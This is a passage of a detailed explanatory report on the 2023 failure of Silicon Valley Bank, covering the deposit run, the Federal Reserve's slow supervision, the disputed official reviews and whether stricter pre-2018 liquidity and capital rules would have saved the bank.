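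The bank's managers handled the risk of a run in a similar way. From July 2022, the bank's parent company had to pass internal liquidity stress tests, which it failed repeatedly. Managers started to arrange more borrowing capacity but had not finished by March 2023. They also switched to milder assumptions in the tests, which hid part of the shortfall. These tests were the main liquidity requirement that the 2019 rules had left in place for the bank, and its managers could soften them by changing the assumptions.

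The bank's board did little to correct its managers' mistakes. Managers did not properly highlight the liquidity problem in their reports to the directors until November 2022. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. The inspector general found that the directors lacked experience of large banks and failed to hold managers accountable. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. The inspector general also thought that both managers and supervisors had counted on the loyalty of the bank's customers.

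Later evidence supports this account. In 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned an outside review from Starling, a consulting firm, which interviewed 16 employees of the San Francisco Fed. McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* reports that one examiner described "inadequate talent or expertise" among the staff who were supposed to check the bank's risk-taking. Another thought the bank might have had only one person covering the risks from outside suppliers. The examiners had an interest in blaming the bank because critics were blaming them, but their complaints fit the problems that the 2023 reviewers found in the records.

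A federal judge similarly found on 28 August 2026 that the parent's managers had negligently put yield ahead of safety, according to Williams (2026) in *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*. The ruling let the FDIC keep $1.71 billion that the parent's creditors wanted back. Rosengren and Comati (2026), in a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that the weaknesses in risk management arose well before the bank's last year. In a March letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lawmakers complained that the Fed had still not held the executives accountable.

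### From 8 to 10 March 2023

Venture capital funding fell sharply in the second half of 2022. Fewer new deposits came in, and start-ups kept spending what they had. The bank's deposits dropped from about $200 billion at the end of March 2022 to about $166 billion before the run. On 22 February 2023, a *Financial Times* article drew attention to the bank's large bond portfolio.

On 8 March the parent announced a plan to repair its balance sheet. It had sold $21 billion of available-for-sale bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. It planned to sell $2.25 billion of new shares and increase its longer-term borrowing from $15 billion to $30 billion. It also told investors to expect lower growth and income, and acknowledged that two rating agencies were considering negative action.

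The planned share sale would bring in $450 million more than the bank had lost on the bond sale, but the bank had not yet sold the shares. Depositors could also see that it had just taken a large loss on the bonds it was free to sell, and that it held more than four times as many bonds, measured at cost, that it could not sell without revealing a much bigger loss. On the same day Silvergate, another California bank, announced that it would wind down. The inspector general blamed what followed on management's poor communication of the plan, together with other market events.

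On 9 March customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of the bank's deposits and 2.7 times its equity. The $21 billion from its bond sale would have covered only about half of that. Between that evening and the next morning, the bank told supervisors that it expected to lose more than $100 billion in deposits on 10 March. The two days' withdrawals, actual and expected, came to about 85% of its deposits.

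Selling the rest of its bonds would not have raised enough cash, because the bank's held-to-maturity portfolio was worth about $76 billion at market prices and customers wanted to withdraw $100 billion on the second day. The bank was also poorly prepared to borrow against those bonds from the Fed's discount window, which lends to banks that need cash. It had not tested its ability to borrow there in 2022 and did not have the right collateral and procedures in place. The 2023 reviewers thought better preparation would probably not have saved the bank, though it might have made the failure more orderly.

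California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of 10 March and handed it to the FDIC. Two days later the federal government promised to protect all of its depositors. The FDIC first estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion, then lowered the estimate to $16.1 billion in May.

### Why did the money leave so fast?

In 2008 depositors withdrew an estimated $10 billion from Wachovia over eight days and $19 billion from Washington Mutual over sixteen, or about $1.2 billion a day from each bank. Silicon Valley Bank was smaller than either, but it lost more than 30 times that much in a single day. Commentators usually attribute the speed of the run to the kind of customers the bank had, phone banking, and social media.

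The strongest evidence concerns the bank's customers. Withdrawing $40 billion would take two million households at $20,000 each, but only 4,000 companies at $10 million each. Nearly all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, so those companies had good reason to withdraw their money. Many also shared investors, who could advise dozens of companies at once. The Fed's 2023 reviewers described the withdrawals as coordinated and linked them to the bank's network of venture investors and technology firms.

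Phone and online banking let a finance director move money in minutes without visiting a branch, which must remove some delay. How much this contributed is hard to say, because companies could send large sums electronically long before smartphones. The comparison with 2008 cannot isolate the effect of technology either, since the customers were also different. *The Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (Esposito, 2026) treats digitalization as one of several causes, along with the bank's business model, the economy and regulators' choices.

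The 2023 reviewers also said that social media had "fueled" the run, but they had limited grounds for this. The mass withdrawals began on 9 March, and the Federal Reserve explains in the review's preface that staff wrote it in under seven weeks and did not review events after 8 March.

The main academic evidence on social media's role in the run comes from *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023). The third of banks that Twitter users had discussed most beforehand lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run period, and neither losses on bonds nor uninsured deposits explained the gap. Banks with heavier discussion also had larger outflows of uninsured deposits in the first quarter of 2023. The researchers wrote in Fortune (2023) that tweets with the stock ticker of Silicon Valley Bank's parent jumped at about 9 a.m. on 9 March,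 as its share price was falling and around two and a half hours before the general public began discussing the bank.

According to American Banker's *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank. Are other banks at risk?*, the researchers went further and wrote that depositors active on social media "played a central role" in the run. Their strongest result is not evidence of that, because it compares share prices across many banks. It is better evidence that Twitter helped spread the panic than that it started the run. The researchers measured discussion before the run, so the panic cannot have caused that discussion. But banks that are discussed more may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as having more customers in technology.

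*Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that a 2026 analysis by the consulting firm Charles River Associates for Starling found no evidence that social media triggered or accelerated the withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said that 96% of the social media activity related to the run came after the bank's failure was inevitable. She repeated in November testimony that there was no evidence social media drove the withdrawals, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

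The 96% figure depends heavily on when one judges that failure became inevitable. Choosing a later moment would lower the percentage, because fewer posts would come after it. The Fed had not released the full Starling report when Bowman announced the finding, so outsiders could not check the choice. In a June 2026 letter to Bowman, which the Senate Banking Committee published, lawmakers also questioned Starling's independence because of its ties to Randal Quarles, who had led the 2019 rule changes. That concern matters more for the review's verdict on tailoring than for this finding. Clearing Twitter does not obviously benefit Quarles, although it does make it harder for supervisors to blame the failure on a new technology.

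Even if the 96% is right, it measures when the posts appeared, not how much influence they had. Out of 5,000 such posts, for example, 200 would have come before the point of no return. A few of those, from investors whom start-up founders trusted, could have moved billions of dollars, or they may only have repeated what depositors already knew from the announcement of 8 March. Comparing hourly withdrawal records with the times of the posts could help show which came first. But those records wouldn't include the phone calls, emails and private group chats through which investors could have warned the companies they funded.

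## What did supervisors see, and why did they act so slowly?

Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco saw many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses more than a year before it failed. They told the bank to fix its liquidity planning in November 2021 and its board oversight and risk management in May 2022. But they rated it satisfactory overall until August 2022, and the bank never received the enforcement agreement they then drafted. Official reviewers broadly agree that this was too slow but disagree about why. In 2023 the Fed's own reviewers put part of the blame on tailoring and on pressure from Washington to go easier on banks. Michelle Bowman, citing the Starling review she commissioned in 2026, blames a culture of caution and confusion about who had the power to decide.

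### Late to the large-bank group

Until 2018, the Fed's large-bank supervisory group covered banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In that group, a dedicated team follows each bank all year and compares it with its peers. In July 2018 the Board of Governors raised the threshold to $100 billion to match the new law. Federal Reserve reviewers estimated in 2023 that this delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

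During that time, about eight people covered the bank, mostly from a pool of examiners who worked on regional and community banks. The hours they scheduled for it fell more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because the Fed paused some examinations during the pandemic. Across the Federal Reserve System, the number of supervisors fell 3% from 2016 to 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew 37%.

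Examiners gave Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity the top rating, "strong", every year from 2017 to 2021. A common measure for regional banks was the ratio of core deposits to total assets. Core deposits exclude large fixed-term deposits and deposits placed by brokers, but they include the full balance of a start-up's $10 million current account, just as they include a household's savings. By this measure the bank's funding looked fairly stable, although its deposits sat in large, uninsured accounts.

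The bank moved to the large-bank group in February 2021, and the Federal Reserve reviewers found that nobody had planned the handover. Supervisors had held back as the bank approached $100 billion in assets, partly because senior officials in Washington worried that supervisors would "pull forward" large-bank standards before the bank had to meet them. The regional team finished its yearly ratings, and the new team took over in July. The San Francisco Fed asked for a team of 20 but had 15 full-time staff at the end of 2022.

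The timeline below also shows when each of the stricter rules for the bank began, or would have begun.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Board raises the threshold for large-bank supervision to $100 billion |
| February 2021 | Bank moves from the regional group to the large-bank group |
| May–July 2021 | Regional team rates the bank and its parent satisfactory overall |
| June 2021 | Parent's average assets pass $100 billion; Category IV rules begin to phase in |
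| 2 November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on liquidity |
| April 2022 | First capital plan falls due |
| 31 May 2022 | Examiners issue three urgent findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
| July 2022 | Rules on internal liquidity stress tests begin; the bank fails its tests |
| 17 August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank for the first time since at least 2017 and plan an enforcement agreement |
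| 15 November 2022 | Examiners issue a finding on the bank's interest rate models |
| 1 December 2022 | San Francisco team warns senior officials about the bank's liquidity |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Board and name the bank as an example of serious risk |
| 10 March 2023 | Bank fails with the enforcement agreement still in draft |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | Reduced liquidity coverage ratio would have begun |
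| 2024 | First Fed-run stress test would have taken place |

The two requirements that use regulators' own assumptions, the liquidity ratio and the Fed-run stress test, were still months away when the bank failed. Without them, supervisors had to rely on their own examinations to challenge the bank's assessment of itself.

### Thirty-one open findings

Examiners issue supervisory findings in two grades, "matters requiring attention" and the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention". Silicon Valley Bank and its parent had 31 open findings when the bank failed, about three times as many as similar firms. The Fed published a dated list of them in 2023, which can be grouped by subject:

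| Subject | Open findings | Of which urgent | Issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, data and outside suppliers | 15 | 7 | June 2019 to January 2023 |
| Liquidity | 6 | 2 | November 2021 |
| Board, internal audit and risk-management programme | 3 | 3 | May 2022 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 | 0 | August 2021 and August 2022 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 | June 2022 |
| Interest rate models | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |
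| Trust services | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |

Nearly half of the supervisors' findings were about technology, data and suppliers. Only one was about interest rates, the source of the bank's $15 billion unrealised loss, and they issued it eight months after rates began to rise.

Some critics therefore think supervisors worked hard on the wrong things. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared their approach to management consulting and argued that tougher supervision or more rules would not be enough, because examiners needed to focus on core financial risks. According to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026), Bowman said in October 2026 that none of the 54 findings the bank had received since 2019 required it to address its core financial risks.

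Bowman's claim is true only if read narrowly. In their liquidity findings of November 2021, examiners told the bank to improve its stress tests, its contingency funding plan and how it classified its deposits. They did not tell it to hold more cash or sell bonds. Their examination covered how the bank managed liquidity and deliberately excluded how much it had. Still, if the bank had classified its deposits properly, it would have had to recognize that most of its money came from companies likely to withdraw it at the same time. The examiners had found an important weakness, but they did not make the bank fix it.

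### Why the downgrade took until August 2022

In October and November 2021 the new team considered rating the parent's governance "Deficient-1", which is below satisfactory. It had just found that the bank's liquidity management fell short in basic ways. But the regional team had rated the company satisfactory only a few months earlier, and staff from the new team, the San Francisco Fed and the Board decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade. Board staff let the new team postpone its first ratings by six months, which it used to examine governance.

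The governance examination ended in May 2022 with three urgent findings. Supervisors told the bank in August that they had cut its overall rating from 2 to 3, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They rated the parent's governance deficient but its capital and liquidity satisfactory, even though it had been failing its internal liquidity tests since July. Both the company and its supervisors called the shortfall "operational". The reviewers pointed out that the shortfall broke a Fed regulation and should have led to an urgent finding. The supervisors seem to have been waiting for a review of liquidity across several large banks, planned for 2023.

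Supervisors were even slower to act on interest rate risk. Examiners noticed problems in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but raised them only as written advice or spoken comments, which a bank can ignore more easily than a formal finding. In the first half of 2022, the parent company still expected higher rates to increase its interest income. In October, it told supervisors that it expected that income to fall in the fourth quarter. Supervisors issued a formal finding in November and planned another downgrade, but they had not finished it when the bank failed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, officials at a ratings meeting in January 2023 noted that the liquidity rating could rise or fall, depending on what depositors did.

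The August downgrade also created a presumption that supervisors would take informal enforcement action. They chose a memorandum of understanding, an agreement in which a bank commits to fix named problems. The draft covered the board, risk management, liquidity, technology, suppliers and internal audit. The San Francisco Fed, the Board's supervisors and lawyers, and the California regulator all had input, and they lost more time considering whether to wait for upcoming examinations. The Fed's reviewers found that drafting took more than seven months, which must count from about July 2022, when supervisors first showed the new ratings to the parent's directors. The draft was about to go back to the California regulator for more comments when the bank failed.

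The Fed's division of labour made each step harder. The Reserve Banks formally decide the ratings of large banks like this one, but in practice they seek agreement from Board staff before changing a rating. Board staff must also approve enforcement against any bank with more than $100 billion in assets, so the move that gave Silicon Valley Bank more examiners also gave Board staff in Washington the final say on enforcement. Board staff grade the Reserve Banks' supervision too, which gives the San Francisco Fed a reason to defer to them. In 2022 they graded San Francisco's large-bank supervision "strong" and praised the team that was handling Silicon Valley Bank.

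### What each reviewer found

At least six official or commissioned reviews and accounts cover the Fed's supervision of the bank. Their mandates and access to the evidence differed.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concludes that supervisors issued many findings but missed some of the problems that brought the bank down. Staff who had not supervised the bank conducted the review. According to the *Preface* (2023), they had full access to files and internal messages and could interview colleagues, but they were writing with hindsight, and longer work might lead to different conclusions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also published a preliminary review in April 2023.

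In May 2023 the head of California's bank regulator told the Senate that state and federal examiners had both raised concerns about liquidity management from 2021 and interest rate risk from 2022, and that federal examiners led the work on both (Hewlett, 2023). The state had an interest in saying that federal examiners led, but the claim fits the Fed's own records.

The Fed's inspector general published a review in September 2023, as the law requires after a large loss to the deposit insurance fund. The ABA Banking Journal, the magazine of the American Bankers Association, reported that Fed officials had considered removing Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, from the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank, but left him there because removing him might have signalled to the market that the bank was in trouble.

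| Review | Mandate and method | Main finding on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, April 2023 | Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision, asked Fed staff to review rules and supervision; files and interviews, in under seven weeks | Supervisors underrated the risks and then did too little; tailoring and a less assertive stance slowed them |
| GAO, April 2023 | Preliminary review of how regulators handled the 2023 failures | Examiners identified weaknesses but did not escalate in time |
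| Hewlett, May 2023 | Testimony to the Senate on the state's own supervision | State and federal examiners both raised concerns from 2021 |
| Federal Reserve OIG, September 2023 | Legally required review by the Fed's inspector general | Supervision did not adapt as the bank grew, and the move between groups went badly |
| Starling, September 2026 | Outside review for the Fed; largely reassessed three earlier government reviews | Staff knew or should have known of the dangers by March 2022; risk aversion and unclear authority delayed action |
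| Starling, November 2026 | Second interim report; interviews with current and former Fed officials | Staff took substantial action that did not resolve the weaknesses; authority was divided |

The inspector general also said examiners should have looked much more closely at how rising rates would affect the bank's bonds, according to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk*. The Fed's head of supervision replied that the inspector general's findings "reinforce the results" of the April review, beSpacific reported.

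Many reviews agree, but most of them draw on the same Fed files, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Bowman, Starling also found that two international bodies, the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, had repeated the early American reports almost word for word without checking them. That is a fair reason not to count their agreement as separate evidence, though the early reports could still be right.

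### Did tailoring slow the supervisors?

Barr's reviewers thought that tailoring had slowed supervision by raising the size at which a bank entered the large-bank group. There is good evidence for this, since the threshold and the dates are on record and the new team was still getting to know the bank when rates began to rise. The inspector general agreed that the 2019 rules were one reason supervision did not keep pace with the bank's growth, according to a February 2026 letter to Bowman published by the Senate Banking Committee.

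The reviewers also thought the Fed's leaders had made examiners more hesitant. Staff repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to produce more evidence for each criticism and to show that they had followed due process. No written policy required any of this. But in 2018 and 2021 the Fed said publicly that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, which gave examiners another reason to be careful.

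In the clearest example, from 2021, supervisors had told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The other evidence comes mainly from interviews, and the reviewers admitted that the overall effect was hard to judge. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog called these conclusions the most interesting and the most nebulous in the review.

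Bowman gave a different explanation on 18 September 2026, when she presented Starling's first results in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026). According to Once, she said, "The delays in supervisory action were not caused by the regulatory tailoring mandate." Starling had found that examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake, and that nobody was sure who had the authority to decide.

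Examiners have an incentive to wait. An examiner who pushes for a downgrade may have to defend it against the bank's lawyers, doubtful colleagues and officials in Washington. One who waits faces no complaints if the bank survives and shares the blame with dozens of others if it fails.

Bowman also cleared Randal Quarles, the former vice chair for supervision who led the 2019 changes, noting that he stepped down in October 2021, before the bank's problems were most apparent. That timing is a good answer to the charge that he personally blocked action in 2022, but a weaker one to the claim that his policies shaped how examiners worked, because habits can outlast the person who encouraged them. The team postponed its ratings in the autumn of 2021, around the time he left, and staff told the 2023 reviewers that the higher burden of proof was part of the reason.

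The two sides are also answering slightly different questions, so they can both be right. Barr's reviewers wrote that the Board's approach to tailoring "impeded" supervision. According to EconoTimes, Bowman said that Starling had rejected the idea that the law and the rule changes "prevented" the Fed from acting. Congress did not require the Fed to raise the threshold for its large-bank supervisory group, so even if the law was not at fault, the Board's decision to raise it may have been.

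The events of 2022 fit Bowman's account better. By then the bank was in the large-bank group, supervisors had a bigger team and a list of serious findings, and nothing in the 2018 law stopped them from downgrading the bank that January. The 2023 reviewers also described a slow process that relied on consensus and had unclear lines of authority. They noted that many of the problems were similar to those found in earlier reviews of Fed supervision, so the caution was probably not new.

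Tailoring therefore explains well why close supervision started so late, but it does little to explain why supervisors spent months on a single downgrade and never delivered the enforcement agreement. It is still uncertain whether the Fed's softer stance made a cautious institution noticeably slower. Comparing how long examiners took to escalate similar problems before and after 2018 would test this better than more interviews about the atmosphere at the time.

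### Inaction or ineffective action?

Starling's first report described supervisors who were afraid to act, while the second said they had done a great deal. According to EconoTimes, Bowman testified that staff had taken substantial action, but that this action did not resolve the bank's vulnerabilities because the Board and the Reserve Banks shared responsibility and authority.

The two descriptions are compatible if "action" means different things in each. Examiners often issued findings, held regular meetings and wrote warnings, but they rarely took the steps that could force a bank to change, such as a downgrade or an enforcement agreement. Someone afraid of making a mistake might well issue a sixth finding on technology before proposing a downgrade that several other offices would have to accept.

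But the reports point to different remedies. If examiners are too timid, the Fed could reward them for speaking up or protect them when they turn out to be wrong. If they act but cannot get a decision, the Fed needs to settle who decides. The lack of a decision fits the 2022 record better, since the San Francisco team had already raised the main problems and still could not finish the agreement. Timidity fits the autumn of 2021, when staff considered a downgrade but held back for lack of evidence.

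Starling also asked who was supposed to be in charge. Of the four people who had held the post of vice chair for supervision or done its work, three described its authority as executive, meaning roughly that the vice chair could direct supervision. The fourth described it as federated, or shared across the Federal Reserve System. If the people at the top understood the job differently, examiners in San Francisco could hardly have known whose approval was enough.

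The Fed now requires examination teams to report monthly to its supervision leaders on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. This should make hesitation easier to see, although examiners must still choose to report their doubts. Bowman has also cut the Board's supervision division by about 30%. Fewer layers could speed up decisions, but the 2023 reviewers thought too few people had supervised Silicon Valley Bank as it grew.

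### Can outsiders check the Starling reports?

The Fed withheld the full report behind Bowman's September announcement, and Starling's co-founder then said the firm could not share it without its client's permission. Three days after the announcement, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) said the first report assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. By 15 October, Bowman was calling the assessment newly released. Law360's *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access* reports that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained that some outside experts had seen a report early and wanted to know who had chosen them.

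Starling found in its second report, published on 30 November, that the problems in supervision were persistent and went beyond any particular official or policy, according to *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. The firm plans four reports in all and expects to publish the last early in 2027, with expert assessments and policy recommendations to follow.

Much of what the public has heard about both reports came from Bowman's speeches and testimony, and her summaries have varied. In September she said that staff knew, or should have known, about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. In October she said that they knew at least nine full months before the failure, which means by June 2022. These dates don't contradict each other, but the gap matters because the examiners issued three urgent findings during it. By March they had found fault with the bank's liquidity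 planning, technology and lending procedures, but they did not issue the urgent findings on its board, internal audit and risk-management programme until 31 May.

### Who reviews the reviewers?

Critics attacked the review months before it produced any findings. The American Prospect (2026) reports that Warren and Senators Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal objected that Bowman had voted for the 2019 rules and supported a less assertive style of supervision. She was therefore commissioning a review of her own decisions. The June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee added the complaint about the firm's ties to Quarles.

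American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (2026) confirmed that Quarles had done work for Starling. Its advisers include Gary Cohn, a former economic adviser to President Trump, and Bill Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed. Dennis Kelleher of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, said that Bowman had already announced the review's conclusions in her speeches. In July, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked the Fed's inspector general to consider whether the review was government waste, since at least three official reviews already existed. It also cited reports that Starling had asked for two extensions and wanted better contract terms.

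Bowman's case for a new review goes back to a June 2023 speech (Federal Reserve, 2023). She complained that the Barr review was the work of one governor, that the other governors had no chance to contribute, and that it relied on a limited number of unattributed interviews. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* states that the new review is not about assigning blame.

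Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a research centre in Washington, supported an outside review and pointed out that Barr's reviewers had not mentioned Becker's seat on the San Francisco Fed's board, an awkward fact for the Fed. Stephen Scott, Starling's founder, said that his team had also interviewed several of the bank's independent directors, whose accounts were missing from the earlier reviews. He said that more than one but fewer than ten former Fed employees had refused to talk to him.

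Both sides have a conflict of interest. Barr had been vice chair for supervision since July 2022, so his staff were reviewing months in which he was in charge, and a finding that blamed his predecessor's policies suited him. Bowman voted for those policies, so she benefits if the review blames the Fed's culture instead. She also wants to reorganize supervision, and blaming divided authority helps her case.

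These motives are good reasons to check the findings, but they are not evidence that any particular finding is wrong. The Federal Reserve published the main letters that examiners sent to the bank, so outsiders can check what supervisors told the bank and when. Outsiders cannot check the interviews in the same way, and both the claim that pressure from Washington made examiners timid and the claim that they were timid anyway depend heavily on what staff said in private.

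## Would the older, stricter rules have saved the bank?

The older rules probably would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. That winter, the bank would have been $8 billion to $14 billion short of the liquid assets the old liquidity rule required. Making up that shortfall would have covered only a small part of the $142 billion that customers then tried to withdraw in two days. The old capital rule would have lowered the bank's measured capital by $1.9 billion, but the bank would still have been far above the minimum. The old rules would have been more likely to change the bank's behavior in 2020 and 2021, when it was buying the bonds that later lost so much value. Even then, it could have met most of the rules cheaply without reducing its exposure to interest rates.

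Both sides in this debate tend to treat two claims as one: that the old rules would have stopped the run of 9 and 10 March, and that they would have forced an earlier correction, so that the run might have been smaller or never started. The size of the March withdrawals is evidence only about the first claim. The Federal Reserve's 2023 *Key Takeaways* separates the two, saying that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would likely have made the bank more resilient.

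The case for an earlier correction depends on timing. The Federal Reserve worked out when each of the old requirements would have reached the bank:

| Requirement | Under the old rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| Resolution plan for the holding company | From July 2019 | None |
| First Fed-run stress test | 2020, then every year | Due in 2024 |
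| Bank's own capital stress tests | Twice a year | Ended after 2018 |
| Full liquidity coverage ratio | After foreign exposure passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020 | None |
| Deduction of losses on available-for-sale bonds | On the same condition | None |

### Which liquidity ratio would have applied?

Silicon Valley Bank would have failed the full liquidity coverage ratio under the old rules but passed the milder version. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets had to meet the milder version, which bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* describes as effectively 70% of the full ratio, calculated monthly instead of daily. Silicon Valley Bank would have faced the full ratio only because its foreign exposure had passed $10 billion.

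Fed staff calculated both versions from the liquidity reports that the bank had been sending them since January 2022:

| Month | Full ratio, % | 70% version, % |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 99.3 | 102.1 |
| June 2022 | 89.5 | 101.8 |
| September 2022 | 73.2 | 102.5 |
| December 2022 | 90.8 | 103.1 |
| February 2023 | 82.6 | 102.5 |

In all twelve months, the bank would have missed the full ratio but met the milder one. (Dividing 90.8% by 0.7 gives 130%, well above the 103% in the table, probably because the rule limits how far a parent company can count liquid assets held in its bank.) The Roosevelt Institute's *How 2018 Regulatory Rollbacks Set the Stage* (2023), published within days of the failure, argued that the milder ratio would have applied to the bank and urged regulators to restore it. The Fed's later figures suggest that restoring it would have made no difference in this case.

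Under the full ratio, the bank would have needed about $8 billion more in liquid assets in December and $14 billion more in February. It would probably have held even more, because banks usually keep a margin above the minimum. The extra $14 billion would have covered a third of the withdrawals on 9 March, or a tenth of the two-day total.

The formula did not allow for a run of that size. The shortfalls imply that it projected outflows of roughly $80 billion to $90 billion over 30 days. Duffie wrote in *Silicon Valley Bank and Beyond* that more money left the bank in a single day than the ratio had projected for a month. That is true of the $100 billion the bank expected to lose on 10 March, but not of the $42 billion customers asked to withdraw the day before.

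The bank might also have avoided the full ratio. Randal Quarles, who led the 2019 rule changes, argued in the next chapter of the same book that the bank would have cut its foreign exposure from the $14 billion it had when it failed to below $10 billion. The Fed's reviewers accepted that it might have done so. A $4 billion reduction is small for a bank with $209 billion in assets, but Quarles gave no figures for what the foreign business was worth to the bank, and he had an interest in defending his own rules.

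### Passing the ratio with the wrong bonds

If the bank had stayed under the full ratio, it could have met the requirement by changing the type of bonds it bought. Mortgage bonds from government agencies can make up at most 40% of the liquid assets that count towards the ratio. A bank with $30 billion in cash and Treasury bonds and $90 billion in agency bonds can count only $20 billion of the agency bonds, for a total of $50 billion. If it swaps $10 billion of agency bonds for Treasuries, it has $40 billion in cash and Treasuries and can count almost $27 billion of agency bonds. The amount that counts rises to about $67 billion, although the bank still holds $120 billion in all.

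Greg Feldberg of the Yale School of Management found that this cap made Silicon Valley Bank fail the ratio, according to *What we are learning from the collapse of SVB and Signature* (2023), by the law firm Clifford Chance. If he was right, swapping about $8 billion of bonds would have closed even the $14 billion gap of February 2023. Clifford Chance agreed with him that the bank could easily have moved into long-dated Treasuries. Quarles made the same argument and added that the bank would have kept the same interest rate risk.

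When rates rise, a long-dated Treasury bond loses about as much value as a mortgage bond of the same duration. The Congressional Research Service noted that Treasuries get the most favourable treatment under the ratio, which is not meant to address falls in their market value. Switching from mortgage bonds to Treasuries would have been easy in 2020 and 2021, when the bank was investing billions of dollars of new deposits. It would have been much harder by late 2022, because the bank had by then classified most of its bonds as held to maturity.

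### The 200% estimate

The most detailed case against the old liquidity rule is *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (Russo, 2023), by the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Russo claimed that the bank would have needed a liquidity ratio of 200% to survive the run, and that a ratio of 100% would have cut its risk of running out of cash by less than 1%. He repeated both claims in American Banker in 2024, when regulators were considering tighter liquidity rules.

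The 200% is a simple division. Feldberg had estimated the outflow that the formula would expect at $71 billion, and $142 billion is twice that. Other estimates of the expected outflow give different answers. Russo also cites Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, who used two possible outflows:

| Estimate | Expected outflow, $ billion | Liquid assets, $ billion | Full ratio | Ratio needed to cover $142 billion |
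|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson, lower outflow | 52 | 53 | 101% | 273% |
| Nelson, higher outflow | 70 | 53 | 75% | 203% |
| Feldberg | 71 | 53 | 75% | 200% |
| Fed staff, December 2022 | about 87 | about 79 | 91% | about 163% |
| Fed staff, February 2023 | about 80 | about 66 | 83% | about 176% |

The Fed published only its ratios and shortfalls, and the other numbers in its two rows are calculated from them. Its estimates are probably the best because its staff had the bank's own liquidity reports. The Fed released these estimates more than two weeks before Russo's report, which still used the outsiders' figures. With the Fed's estimates, his 200% falls to between 160% and 180%, still far above what any US bank had to meet.

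Russo also misstated why the full ratio would have applied. He wrote that the bank had more than $50 billion in assets, but assets of that size triggered only the milder version. He later noted that the bank could have moved to the milder version by reducing its foreign exposure, which helps his case.

His other claim is much weaker. Russo took the bank's total deposits at the end of each quarter since 2001 and assumed their growth follows a bell curve. The average was 4.33% a quarter, with a standard deviation of 7.28%. To represent a crisis, he set the average to zero and doubled the standard deviation. In this model, a solvent bank runs out of cash if its deposits fall by more than its liquid assets in one quarter. With the $52.9 billion that Silicon Valley Bank held, the probability of this is about 0.7%. With $71 billion, enough for a ratio of 100%, it is about 0.02%.

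The "less than 1%" is a drop of between 0.6 and 0.7 percentage points from a starting risk of 0.7%. Meeting the old rule would therefore have removed about 97% of the risk in Russo's model. The drop looks small because the bank's starting risk in the model was almost zero.

The model is of little use for March 2023 in any case. Even in Russo's crisis quarter, losing $142 billion of deposits is more than eleven standard deviations from the average, which practically never happens on a bell curve. He defended the bell curve because the sum of many daily withdrawals tends towards one. That holds when withdrawals are mostly independent, but in a run customers leave because others are leaving. He also limited the calculation to a solvent bank, and Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses were about as large as its equity.

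Russo's 200% estimate is a sound response to the claim that the old ratio would have covered the run. But he treated the $142 billion as fixed, so his estimate cannot show whether a bank that had followed stricter rules since 2020 would have faced the same run.

Requiring enough liquidity to survive such a run could sharply reduce lending. Duffie thinks banks would realistically need to cover close to 100% of large uninsured deposits, compared with the 25% or 40% that the rule assumes for some business accounts. In his example, a hypothetical bank has 900 in business deposits, 300 in liquid assets and 1,300 in loans. Covering all the business deposits would raise its liquid assets to 1,000 and cut its loans to 600. Duffie would instead let banks count loans that they have pledged in advance at the Fed's discount window. Neither the old rules nor the 2019 rules counted these loans, and Silicon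 Valley Bank had made few preparations to borrow there.

### What the old capital rule would have deducted

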